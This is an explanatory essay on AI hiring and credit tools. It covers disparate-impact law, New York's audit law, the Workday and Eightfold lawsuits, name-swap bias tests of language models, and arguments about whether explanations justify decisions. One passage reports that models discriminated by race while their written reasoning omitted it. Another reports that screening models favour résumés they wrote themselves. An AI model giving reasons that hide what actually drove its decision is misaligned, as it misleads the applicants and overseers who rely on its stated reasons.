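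In an opinion dated 9 June, the Justice Department argues that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to consider race to avoid being sued. The department would require employers to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and would presume that selection procedures are job-related. It also objects to the paperwork, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion-related study alone. According to Husch Blackwell's summary of their reply, former agency leaders say that the Supreme Court has long held that both halves of Title VII can operate together, and that the department relies on a concurrence no other justice joined.

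The complaint about paperwork is fair, at least for small employers. The presumption is much harder to accept for a résumé model. People can't look at a large neural network's ranking and argue about whether it relates to the job, as they can with a typing test for typists, so presuming that it does would excuse the employer from finding out.

The opinion does not bind courts, and rescinding the Guidelines would not change the statute. Ogletree points out that employers would still need their defence but would lose the accepted method of proving it, and advises them to keep their validation records.

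### What the impact ratio can and cannot show

An employer normally has to validate a method only if it has an adverse impact. The usual first check is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Suppose a model screens job applicants for the example lender and selects 40 of 200 women and 60 of 200 men for interview. The selection rates are 20% and 30%, a ratio of 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact.

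The ratio does not reflect sample size. If the model were equally likely to choose men and women, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. If it chose 4 of 20 women and 6 of 20 men, the ratio would again be 0.67, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 72% of the time. The Guidelines therefore also consider statistical significance, and a ratio above 0.80 can still count against an employer if the difference is statistically significant and matters in practice.

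Combining results across jobs can completely hide unequal selection rates. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for office jobs. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.50 for each kind of job, but overall the tool selects 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, a ratio of 1.00. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports a Stanford finding that a hiring tool can pass an overall bias audit and still systematically screen people out.

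A good ratio also doesn't show that a tool's selections are related to the job. A tool that chose 25% of applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1.00 in a large sample but would be useless to the employer. A bad ratio, such as the 0.67, could come from a genuine job requirement, a biased model, or a difference in who applied.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has enforced a law built around this ratio since July 2023. An employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no passing ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although the published figure might help someone sue.

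For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity among the people the employer picks. If 100 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men score above the median, the audit's ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 40, and 30 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33. The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not find discrimination by age or disability.

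Compliance looks poor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with an unfavourable ratio has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, so the published audits probably aren't typical.

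*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, but a fine does little to deter violations if the city rarely checks for them. The New York state comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the responsible department had received two complaints in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about AI hiring tools were misdirected. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

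The small number of complaints isn't surprising, because candidates who never receive a notice have no way of knowing that a tool was used.

### Other hiring rules

Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in effect since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated systems. They require employers to keep the related records for four years and can treat a vendor that screens applicants as the employer's agent. They don't require a bias audit, but whether an employer tested its system, the quality and results of the testing, and what the employer did about them all count as evidence in a discrimination case. This gives employers a better reason to test than New York's law does, since failing to act on a test's results can hurt their case. The state's separate privacy rules on automated decisions add notice and access rights from January 2027.

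In Illinois, an amendment in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell applicants and workers when they use AI for hiring, promotion and similar decisions. The amendment doesn't require employers to measure whether their use of AI has a discriminatory effect. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

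The EU's Platform Work Directive gives a stronger right to an explanation, but mainly to people who already work through an app, such as drivers and couriers. They can ask for an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and talk to a human contact about it. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review and should get an answer within two weeks. A human must make the decision to suspend or close an account.

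Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Directives do not by themselves bind private companies, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the new right against a platform yet. Job applicants in other sectors have to rely on the GDPR until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US case on AI hiring tools depends largely on who can show what the software did. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after companies using its platform rejected him more than 100 times, often within minutes. In 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let him argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim.

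In June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed, because Workday allegedly directed the screening from its headquarters there. Sellers reports that she also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology uses only job qualifications. The two positions may be closer than they look, because a faithful explanation that listed "employment gap" would name no protected trait but would still support the disability claim.

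Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports that by September applicants were also seeking class status. Workday responded with two filings on 10 November, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In the first, it opposes nationwide classes that it says would include millions of people. In the second, it asks the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Judge Lin will hear both on 9 March 2027.

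Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of those 15,000. Each customer separately switches on and configures the three disputed features, and recruiters make the decisions. Workday adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained contain no ages.

Workday also points out that applicants in the lawsuit describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because people who got the job don't join a lawsuit over rejection. The applicants' declarations would describe the same outcomes whether or not the features had changed anyone's chances, so the court would need to compare rejection rates at the two groups of employers.

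| Question | Evidence that would help the applicants | Evidence that would help Workday |
|---|---|---|
| Did the AI process this application? | A log entry or a stored score | Settings showing that the feature was off |
| Did it affect the outcome? | Rejections that closely follow the scores, or come before anyone opened the file | Recruiters who often rejected high scorers and advanced low ones |
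| Did it hit one group harder? | Results by age, race, sex and disability, job by job | Similar rates among comparable applicants |
| Does the score relate to the job? | An equally effective and less harmful method | A validation study for that kind of job |

Workday and its customers hold nearly all of this evidence. An explanation of how the model weighs a résumé would help the applicants only with the last two questions, which they can't reach until they have answered the first.

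Workday's argument about recruiters also depends on how people use recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen equally qualified candidates with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. A recruiter's approval of a rejection is therefore weak evidence that the score didn't affect the decision.

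The Justice Department's opinion wouldn't end the case even if the court adopted it, because it expressly excludes age claims. Age discrimination law has its own, easier defence, which requires the employer to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

### Whether an applicant's score is a consumer report

In a second lawsuit, filed in January 2026, two job applicants are trying to obtain the missing records through credit-reporting law. They sued Eightfold AI, which sells software for matching candidates to jobs. They allege that Eightfold gathers information from beyond their applications and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how well each person is likely to suit a job. They argue that this makes the score a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, like a background check. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses what candidates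 share or its customers supply.

The label would give applicants substantial rights. An employer would need an applicant's written permission to get the report, and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The applicant could dispute errors, and the vendor would have to investigate. The CFPB took a similar view of hiring scores in a 2024 circular, but withdrew that circular in 2025 along with its credit circulars.

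The case may depend on where the data come from. A vendor that collects information on people and sells assessments of them resembles a credit bureau, while one that only runs software on the employer's own files has a better argument that it is supplying a tool. Even a complete win would mostly help people with errors in their files. An applicant could correct a record that omits a qualification, but the Act doesn't require the vendor to show that a score of 2 out of 5 predicts anything about the job.

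### Tests of language models on résumés

Researchers can test for unequal treatment without access to a vendor's records by changing only the name on a résumé and comparing the results. Economists used this method on human employers long before language models existed. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out about 5,000 résumés, and those with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks.

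Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three language models that rank documents by how closely they match a search, using more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%. These figures are shares of tests, so they don't measure how large the preferences were or how many people would lose an interview.

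An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five chatbots score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The chatbots gave women higher scores than similar men and gave Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off, these differences would change the chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that simple tests can miss larger differences in interview rates between demographic groups. Earlier work had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to prevent them. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in both commercial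 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and open ones.

Where gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, the opposite of Wilson and Caliskan's result on race. Title VII protects everyone, so an employer can't treat these gaps as a harmless correction. The difference between the results also means that a finding for one model, or one way of asking, is a poor guide to another. A 12-percentage-point gap gives an impact ratio of 0.77 if the selection rates are 40% and 52%, but 0.87 if they are 80% and 92%, so only the first would fail the four-fifths rule.

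Removing names didn't solve the problem, because the models could still infer race from details such as the college a candidate had attended. Their written reasoning didn't mention race, which is consistent with the results of other tests of models' stated reasons.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models themselves. As a model reads a résumé, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Using a simple artificial dataset, they found the direction in which these numbers differ between, say, men and women, and moved every candidate to the same position along it:

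h′ = h − (h · u)u + mu

Here h is the original list of numbers, u is the direction (with length 1), h · u is the candidate's position along it, and m is the midpoint between the two groups. If women average 3 and men −1, the edit moves everyone to 1 along this direction and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5, while performance on other tasks barely changed.

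This edit is one of the more convincing practical uses of looking inside a model, because it kept working in realistic settings where written instructions had failed. But it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an employer renting a commercial model normally doesn't have. It also removes only the influence carried by the chosen direction, and an unbiased score can still be irrelevant to the job. Employers in the US can't instead add points for a disadvantaged group afterwards, because Title VII forbids them to adjust test scores or cut-offs by race or sex.

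Name tests and impact ratios can disagree even when both are correct. A model that penalises career breaks may give "James" and "Mary" the same score on identical résumés and still reject more women. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by researchers at Eightfold, measured impact ratios on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. The lowest ratio across racial groups was 0.957 for Eightfold's own model and 0.809 for the best general language model. Eightfold's model also had a higher AUC, 0.85 against 0.77. A specialised model may well be better, but Eightfold was testing its own product, so somebody independent should repeat the test.

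Developers have since replaced most of the general models in these studies, so an employer should rerun the tests on the version it uses.

### Applicants who write for the screener

Applicants know that software may screen their résumés first, and many write with that in mind. Some state their skills more clearly, which helps everybody. Others try to influence the screening in ways unrelated to their ability. Employers then face the same robustness problem as lenders do when people borrow from relatives to lower their credit utilisation for a week.

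Résumé scores can also become less reliable without any intent to deceive. They can depend on which writing tool a candidate used, which is very weak evidence of whether the candidate can do the job. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to favor résumés they wrote. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés.

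Automatically rejecting suspicious applications would also reject honest applicants. Suppose 2% of 10,000 applicants try to manipulate the screener, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 3% of everyone else. The detector would flag 180 manipulators and 294 honest applicants. A person should therefore review flagged files. Limiting how much unverified text can affect the result is safer still, and employers can do this by checking qualifications separately and giving more weight to a supervised work sample.

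### What a higher standard would require

An employer should write down what the job requires before it chooses a tool, then check whether the tool's scores predict who meets those requirements. It can learn about the people it would otherwise reject far more cheaply than a lender can. Suppose the example lender is hiring, and its model picks 100 of 400 applicants for interview. The lender could add 20 at random from the other 300 without telling the interviewers who they are. After five rounds, it could compare 100 randomly chosen applicants with 500 that the model chose. If both groups got offers at similar rates, the model would be adding little. The job performance of the people hired from each group would later provide better evidence.

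The employer should calculate impact ratios for each job at the cut-off it actually uses, and publish them with the numbers of applicants. For every application, it should record the model version, the score, and whether a recruiter saw the score before deciding. It should tell rejected applicants that software ranked them, which requirement they appeared not to meet, and how to correct a mistake. A reason such as "no forklift licence on file" would take almost no effort to send, and the applicant could act on it the same day.

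A vendor should keep a record, usable by an applicant's lawyer or a regulator, of which features each customer switched on and which applications those features processed. Without it, people like those in the Workday collective can't find out whether they have a case. The vendor is also best placed to validate the tool, because it can pool data from customers hiring for similar jobs. Ten customers that each hire 20 people a year would supply the 194 employees needed within a year, while one alone would take about a decade. The vendor should also rerun name tests with customers' real instructions before every update, and give independent auditors access to the model's internals.

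A vendor should also look for equally accurate versions of its model that exclude fewer people, since such versions often exist and courts consider them at the third step of a Title VII analysis. But under the Justice Department's reading, choosing a model for its racial results could itself be discrimination. A vendor can reduce that risk by comparing designs before launch and recording the job-related reasons for its choice, but some vendors will find it safer not to look for alternatives until a court rules on the point.

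## Why a true explanation may not justify a decision

An employer could tell rejected applicants exactly how its software ranked them and still have no evidence that the ranking relates to the job. Lenders and hospitals can be in the same position. Even if every explanation described the model's computation with complete accuracy, a refused borrower could reasonably ask whether the refusal was acceptable.

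### The argument

1. Whoever makes a serious decision that harms a person owes that person reasons that make it acceptable.
2. An explanation of a model identifies the inputs that moved the score.
3. The fact that an input moved the score does not show that it should have.
4. An explanation therefore does not discharge the duty by itself.

Ana lost 50 points because she had both a late payment and high card utilisation. If she asks why that combination should lower her score by 50 points, the lender would need evidence about borrowers and an argument that using this evidence against her is fair. Describing the formula in more detail wouldn't answer her question.

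In everyday cases, an explanation often seems to be enough. A bank that refuses people who never repaid its last loan rarely has to say why that matters, but only because everyone already believes that such people are a bad risk. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that intuition usually supplies this link between explanation and justification without anyone acknowledging it.

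This argument may define explanation too narrowly, since a fuller account could include the reasons for the rule. That account would already contain a justification, however, and the law often requires much less. Under the CFPB's comments on credit refusals, stating "age of automobile" as the reason can be sufficient.

### A clear rule that makes no sense

Suppose the example lender adds a 50-point deduction for cars more than ten years old. Ben, who has a late payment and a new job, would have passed with a score of 640, but his car is twelve years old, so he scores 590 and the lender refuses him. He understands the rule but can't see why his car's age should matter.

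Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable if it is too complex for people to follow, and nonintuitive if people can follow it but can't make sense of the relationships it uses. An explanation can solve the first problem without solving the second. Restricting models to causal relationships wouldn't necessarily help, because the real causes of human behaviour can be just as strange as the correlations.

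The lender could easily invent a story for Ben about why old cars predict default. They break down, and repair bills make people miss payments. But if the data had shown that new cars predict default, the lender could have said that their owners overspend. Selbst and Barocas ran into the same problem with a well-known image model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing their article, they disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow, and they concluded that the story would have been equally convincing with the animals swapped.

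One response is to remove only the factors that are obviously wrong, as doctors did with asthma. Another is to allow only factors with an evident connection to the outcome. Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. Banning every factor without an evident connection would discard some real patterns, which are much of the reason for using machine learning, but keeping them all would risk judging people by coincidences.

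Selbst and Barocas instead want developers to document why the rules are what they are. The record would cover what the developers tried to predict, which alternatives they rejected, what constraints they faced and how staff use the output. Developers could publish it as an impact statement or produce it in a lawsuit. The record would help Ben's lawyer find out whether the lender had tested the car factor on later loans or considered using income instead.

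However, a lender can carefully document a bad decision. The decision to refuse Ben credit would be easier to defend if having an old car still predicted default in later years and among people with similar incomes. Even then, somebody would have to decide whether it is fair to penalise people for having an old car when many of them can't afford to replace it.

### Accurate prediction as a reason

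The lender might reply that accuracy is enough justification. If people with old cars default more often, and a lender may legitimately avoid defaults, then the car's age should count. This is a serious objection, especially in credit, where a default directly harms the lender. Rules optimised for accuracy also look impartial. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) explains that they seem to reflect objective patterns, whereas a committee's rules can be attacked as mere opinion.

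But a factor can predict well for a bad reason. Suppose the lender considers deducting points from applicants who live in a certain postcode. Its past borrowers come from two ethnic groups, and group B defaults more often, perhaps because earlier lenders charged its members higher interest.

| Home address | Group A defaults | Group B defaults | All defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the postcode | 10 of 200 (5%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |
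| Elsewhere | 40 of 800 (5%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |

Overall, borrowers in the postcode default almost twice as often as other borrowers. Within each ethnic group, the postcode makes no difference to the default rate, so it predicts default only because it is a proxy for ethnicity. A lender that judged factors only by accuracy would use the postcode and penalise four times as many people from group B as from group A.

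A refusal letter can truthfully give an applicant's postcode as the reason without revealing that the postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, point out that counterfactual explanations can't reveal this kind of discrimination, because it appears only in the pattern of decisions across many people. They add that an explanation can also wrongly suggest discrimination. An applicant might learn that a different race would have changed the result, when the developer had included race to make the model's errors more equal between groups.

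A model can also be accurate at predicting the wrong thing. Suppose the lender trains a hiring model on its managers' ratings. Managers rate 60% of the employees who join them for drinks after work as good, but only 40% of those who don't, although both groups resolve the same number of complaints. The model could predict ratings well by favouring applicants who seem sociable, and its explanation might truthfully give "plays a team sport" as a reason for a high score. As with the tools trained on re-arrest, its accuracy figures would not reveal the problem, because they would measure how well it predicts ratings, not how well employees do the job.

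Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in ImpactPro, a product that helps decide which patients join a programme for people at high medical risk. It predicts the cost of each patient's care. If one patient's care costs $8,000 a year and an equally ill patient's costs $5,000 because they have more trouble getting appointments, a model that predicts costs correctly will rank the second patient lower.

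Even a good prediction of the right outcome may not lead to a good decision, because the decision can change the outcome. A lender that charges a risky borrower a higher rate also raises the monthly payment, and may cause the default it predicted. Some economists have defended prediction with the example of carrying an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because the decision doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues found no real application like this among those they analysed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues for judging these systems by the effects of using them.

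Wang and colleagues also imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10% more licences. But wealth and neighbourhood turn out to predict accidents, so families move to improve their children's chances. Nobody can plan for when a child will be able to drive, whereas everyone knew in advance how to meet the age limit, even though it was cruder.

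"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that systems which use machine learning to predict a person's future and decide on that basis are illegitimate unless the developer can justify them. The researchers examined eight such systems and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in every one. The flaws include a poor choice of target, distribution shift and a lack of ways to contest decisions. The researchers chose the eight systems for their impact, so the result doesn't show how common the flaws are elsewhere.

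It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on developers, because they hold the evidence. The presumption of illegitimacy is harder to accept without a comparison to the alternatives, since a lender has to choose borrowers somehow and loan officers also make biased and inaccurate predictions. The definition would not cover a committee that invented the example lender's deductions without machine learning, even though the committee might have even less evidence for them.

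### Whether this is a double standard

Human decision-makers often can't explain themselves either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Nobody asks a loan officer to describe the brain processes behind a decision. If Ana would have to accept an officer's honest but incomplete reasons, it may seem unfair to demand more from a formula.

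In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates the double standard argument as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker. The second is that, if so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the argument because people may object to the way in which AI is opaque, even if humans are equally opaque overall. This is plausible because an appeal panel knows from experience that loan officers can be tired, prejudiced or too friendly with an applicant, but it might never think to check whether an X-ray model had used the corners of the image.

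There are also practical reasons to hold models to a higher standard than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend higher standards of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that the law tolerates incomplete reasons from judges because people can't reliably identify their own motives, and it makes no sense to require the impossible. Developers don't have that excuse, because they can build a model whose reasons anyone can read. A company can also rerun a model on a thousand altered applications, which it can't do with a loan officer.

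The double-standard objection does little to weaken the claim that people deserve a justification. Zerilli and colleagues want algorithms to be justified with the kind of practical reasons that people give each other, not with descriptions of a system's internal workings. This fits the argument, because a list of weights isn't a reason of that kind. If loan officers also fail to give acceptable reasons, the natural conclusion is that they should do better.

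### Justifying the rule or the refusal

A different objection is that a lender needs to justify only its rule. Any lender using a rule based on imperfect predictions will refuse some people who would have repaid. If it had to justify each refusal separately, it could never use such a rule, even one that was fair and beneficial overall.

Loi and colleagues develop this view in their proposal for "design publicity", under which organisations would publish the system's goals, how developers made those goals measurable, how well the system achieves them, and proof that they apply it consistently. The example lender might say that it wants to limit losses while treating ethnic groups equally. It would have to define equal treatment and what counts as a loss, for instance a loan more than 90 days overdue within two years. It would also publish its results on both goals and show that it used the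 same formula for every application.

Critics could then challenge each choice. In Loi and colleagues' main example, a stadium uses face recognition to keep out terrorists, and its supplier treats wrongly stopping a fan as equally bad as letting a terrorist in. Security experts could object to that choice once they knew about it, but an explanation of why the system stopped one particular fan would not reveal it.

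For individual decisions, Loi and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a just procedure can make its results just. If a hospital allocates a scarce treatment by lottery and a member of staff overrides the result for the head physician's son, the other patients can rightly complain. The lottery would no longer work if everyone who asked could have an exception. Similarly, an applicant who accepts that a scoring rule is fair may have no claim to an exemption from it.

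This is a good answer to an applicant whose only complaint is bad luck, but it doesn't justify a refusal caused by a wrong record. Even if the late payment on Ana's file belongs to somebody else, the lender can prove that it treated her file exactly like every other. The rule penalises people who paid late, though, and Ana didn't, so it gives no reason to refuse her, however good it is.

The objection is also hard to defend for refusals that an equally accurate model would have reversed. For instance, the rival model described earlier refuses people with high utilisation and a new job, whom the example lender approves. There could be a good reason to refuse them even if half would repay. If a default on a $5,000 loan costs $3,000 and a repaid loan earns $500, lending to 100 of these people would lose $150,000 on the defaults and earn $25,000 on the rest. That reason depends on the costs of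 lending to someone who defaults and of refusing someone who would repay, which neither the accuracy figure nor an explanation of the score includes.

If only one in seven would default, the lender would break even on the group, and profit would give it no reason to refuse. Two models can also be equally accurate and profitable but refuse different people. A lender has to pick one, and using it consistently is better than choosing again for each applicant. But the people it refuses could fairly ask why the lender didn't have a better way to choose, such as picking the model that excludes fewer people from a disadvantaged group. Digital Government Hub summarises an argument that the law should require developers to search for such models. Refused applicants have a stronger complaint if most lenders buy the same model, because most lenders would then refuse them.

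### Good reasons that were not the real reasons

If people deserve acceptable reasons, a lender might try to offer them without explaining how the decision was made. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has defended a version of this approach, which Babic and Cohen discuss. On this view, a bank with a black-box model could give a refused applicant any legitimate reason that fits the data, such as a low credit score, even if it doesn't know what the model relied on.

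Babic and Cohen think it would be insincere to justify a decision with a reason inferred from the pattern of outcomes. They imagine a clerk who has to tell a prisoner why a judge refused parole. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had a high-school equivalency diploma, and gives the prisoner's lack of one as the reason. The judge may never have considered it. The prisoner could spend a year earning the diploma for nothing, and lawyers could waste time challenging a policy that doesn't exist. The clerk would be more honest to say that nobody knows the judge's actual reason, but that the decision is defensible on several grounds.

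Their best example is a racist judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and cites their lack of remorse. If lack of remorse is a legitimate reason for a longer sentence, each decision looks justified on its own, but the judge never applies that reason to white defendants. The only way to detect this is to compare the stated reasons with the pattern of decisions.

Babic and Cohen call post-hoc explanations a "bait and switch" because people are offered the real reasons for a decision but get a plausible substitute. The charge doesn't apply to the perfectly faithful explanation assumed here, which is why they recommend interpretable models, though they accept that some will be less accurate. Their argument does show that a justification can't replace an explanation. Ana can't tell whether the lender's good reasons had anything to do with her refusal unless she knows what it actually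 used to decide.

### Reasons that people can use

Vredenburgh's *The right to explanation* starts from people's need to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy and argues that it matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, whether or not those institutions use AI. Planning requires causal explanations, such as what generally helps people repay loans. Influence and accountability require normative explanations, which state the rule and the main reasons for it.

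Vredenburgh illustrates the difference with Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants would not have known they had grounds to complain. To see the problem, they would have needed to know why the employer thought the test measured suitability for the job.

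People can sometimes find a mistake in a rule without seeing individual cases. The Australian government once estimated welfare claimants' fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year. Seasonal workers earn a lot in some fortnights and nothing in others, so the system sent many of them false debt notices. Anyone who knew the method and had done seasonal work could have spotted the flaw.

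To keep costs down, Vredenburgh would let organisations make decisions with a complex model and explain them with simpler, approximately true rules. Free experts would help people who need it. Babic and Cohen would object that this brings back the insincere explanations they criticise. An approximation is probably good enough for a public debate about lending policy, but not for a borrower contesting one refusal.

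*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, even of a specific bureaucratic decision. Someone could accept this and still think that the lender needs to justify its decision, perhaps by showing its evidence to a regulator instead of to every applicant. That would work for technical evidence that few applicants could assess, but a regulator reading Ana's file would not know that the late payment wasn't hers.

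### Putting contestability first

No organisation can foresee every mistake, so some writers care less about the reasons a person receives than about whether the person can get a bad decision changed. The Dutch benefits scandal supports this view. According to Wang and colleagues, the Netherlands wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud using an algorithm it deployed in 2013. Many of the decisions relied on incorrect data, but the parents had no way to correct the data. The prime minister and the cabinet eventually resigned.

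People need an explanation to know what to dispute. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* connects explanations of individual decisions with challenge and appeal. Selbst and Barocas note that even Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations, concede that a person contesting a decision will probably also need to understand its logic. A counterfactual explanation such as "You would have passed without the late payment" is useful if the late payment is an error, but it doesn't help someone argue that late payments should count for less.

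Wang and colleagues think proper appeals would cancel much of the efficiency that makes automation attractive. That depends on how many people appeal. If a lender refuses 100,000 applicants a year, 5% of them appeal and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 2,500 hours, or about one and a half full-time employees. If everybody appealed, the lender would need about 29 employees. If a lender can't afford one or two reviewers for 100,000 refusals, its claim to be treating people fairly is weak.

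Contestability is not enough on its own, however. Many people never appeal, and those who do can usually spot only the errors in their own file. Nobody in the postcode example could discover from one refusal that postcode was a proxy for ethnicity. An appeal is also useless if the reviewer is allowed to check only the arithmetic.

### What a justification would have to contain

Each of the failures above suggests something that a justified decision needs.

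| What the decision needs | Example where it is missing | How a faithful explanation helps |
|---|---|---|
| A defensible target | The hiring model predicts managers' ratings, not good work | Hardly at all, because it describes how the model predicts the target, not whether the target is right |
| Permitted and relevant factors | The postcode stands in for ethnicity, and the car's age has no clear relevance | It exposes openly prohibited factors, but not proxies, and only raises the question of relevance |
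| Shown performance for people like this one | The lender has no repayment records for people with Ana's marks | It identifies the rule to test, but provides no results |
| Correct data | Somebody else's late payment is on Ana's file | A great deal, if it names the record and the person can recognise the error |
| A review able to change the result | The reviewer only checks the arithmetic | It tells the person what to argue, but doesn't give the reviewer any power |

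Explanations are therefore most useful for finding errors in records and explicit use of prohibited factors. Checking the rest requires evidence from outside the model, such as the developer's records, outcomes for each group and the reviewer's instructions. Even with all five in place, the lender would still have to defend its trade-offs, such as how many good borrowers it will turn away to avoid one default.

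Performance for people like Ana is the hardest item to define. She resembles everyone with a late payment and high utilisation, but also people in her occupation, town and age group, and these groups may all have different default rates. Narrower groups match her more closely but contain fewer borrowers. If 4 out of 20 borrowers defaulted, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The lender should choose the groups before it looks at the results, make them large enough to be informative, and include any group it has reason to think the model serves badly.

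The example lender could defend its target, since lenders are entitled to try to avoid defaults. Late payments and heavy borrowing are clearly relevant, and Ana can check her own record. But the lender has no evidence for the extra 50 points. Until it runs a trial like the one described earlier, a reviewer should be free to give that penalty little weight and consider other evidence, such as whether Ana paid late because of a bank error.
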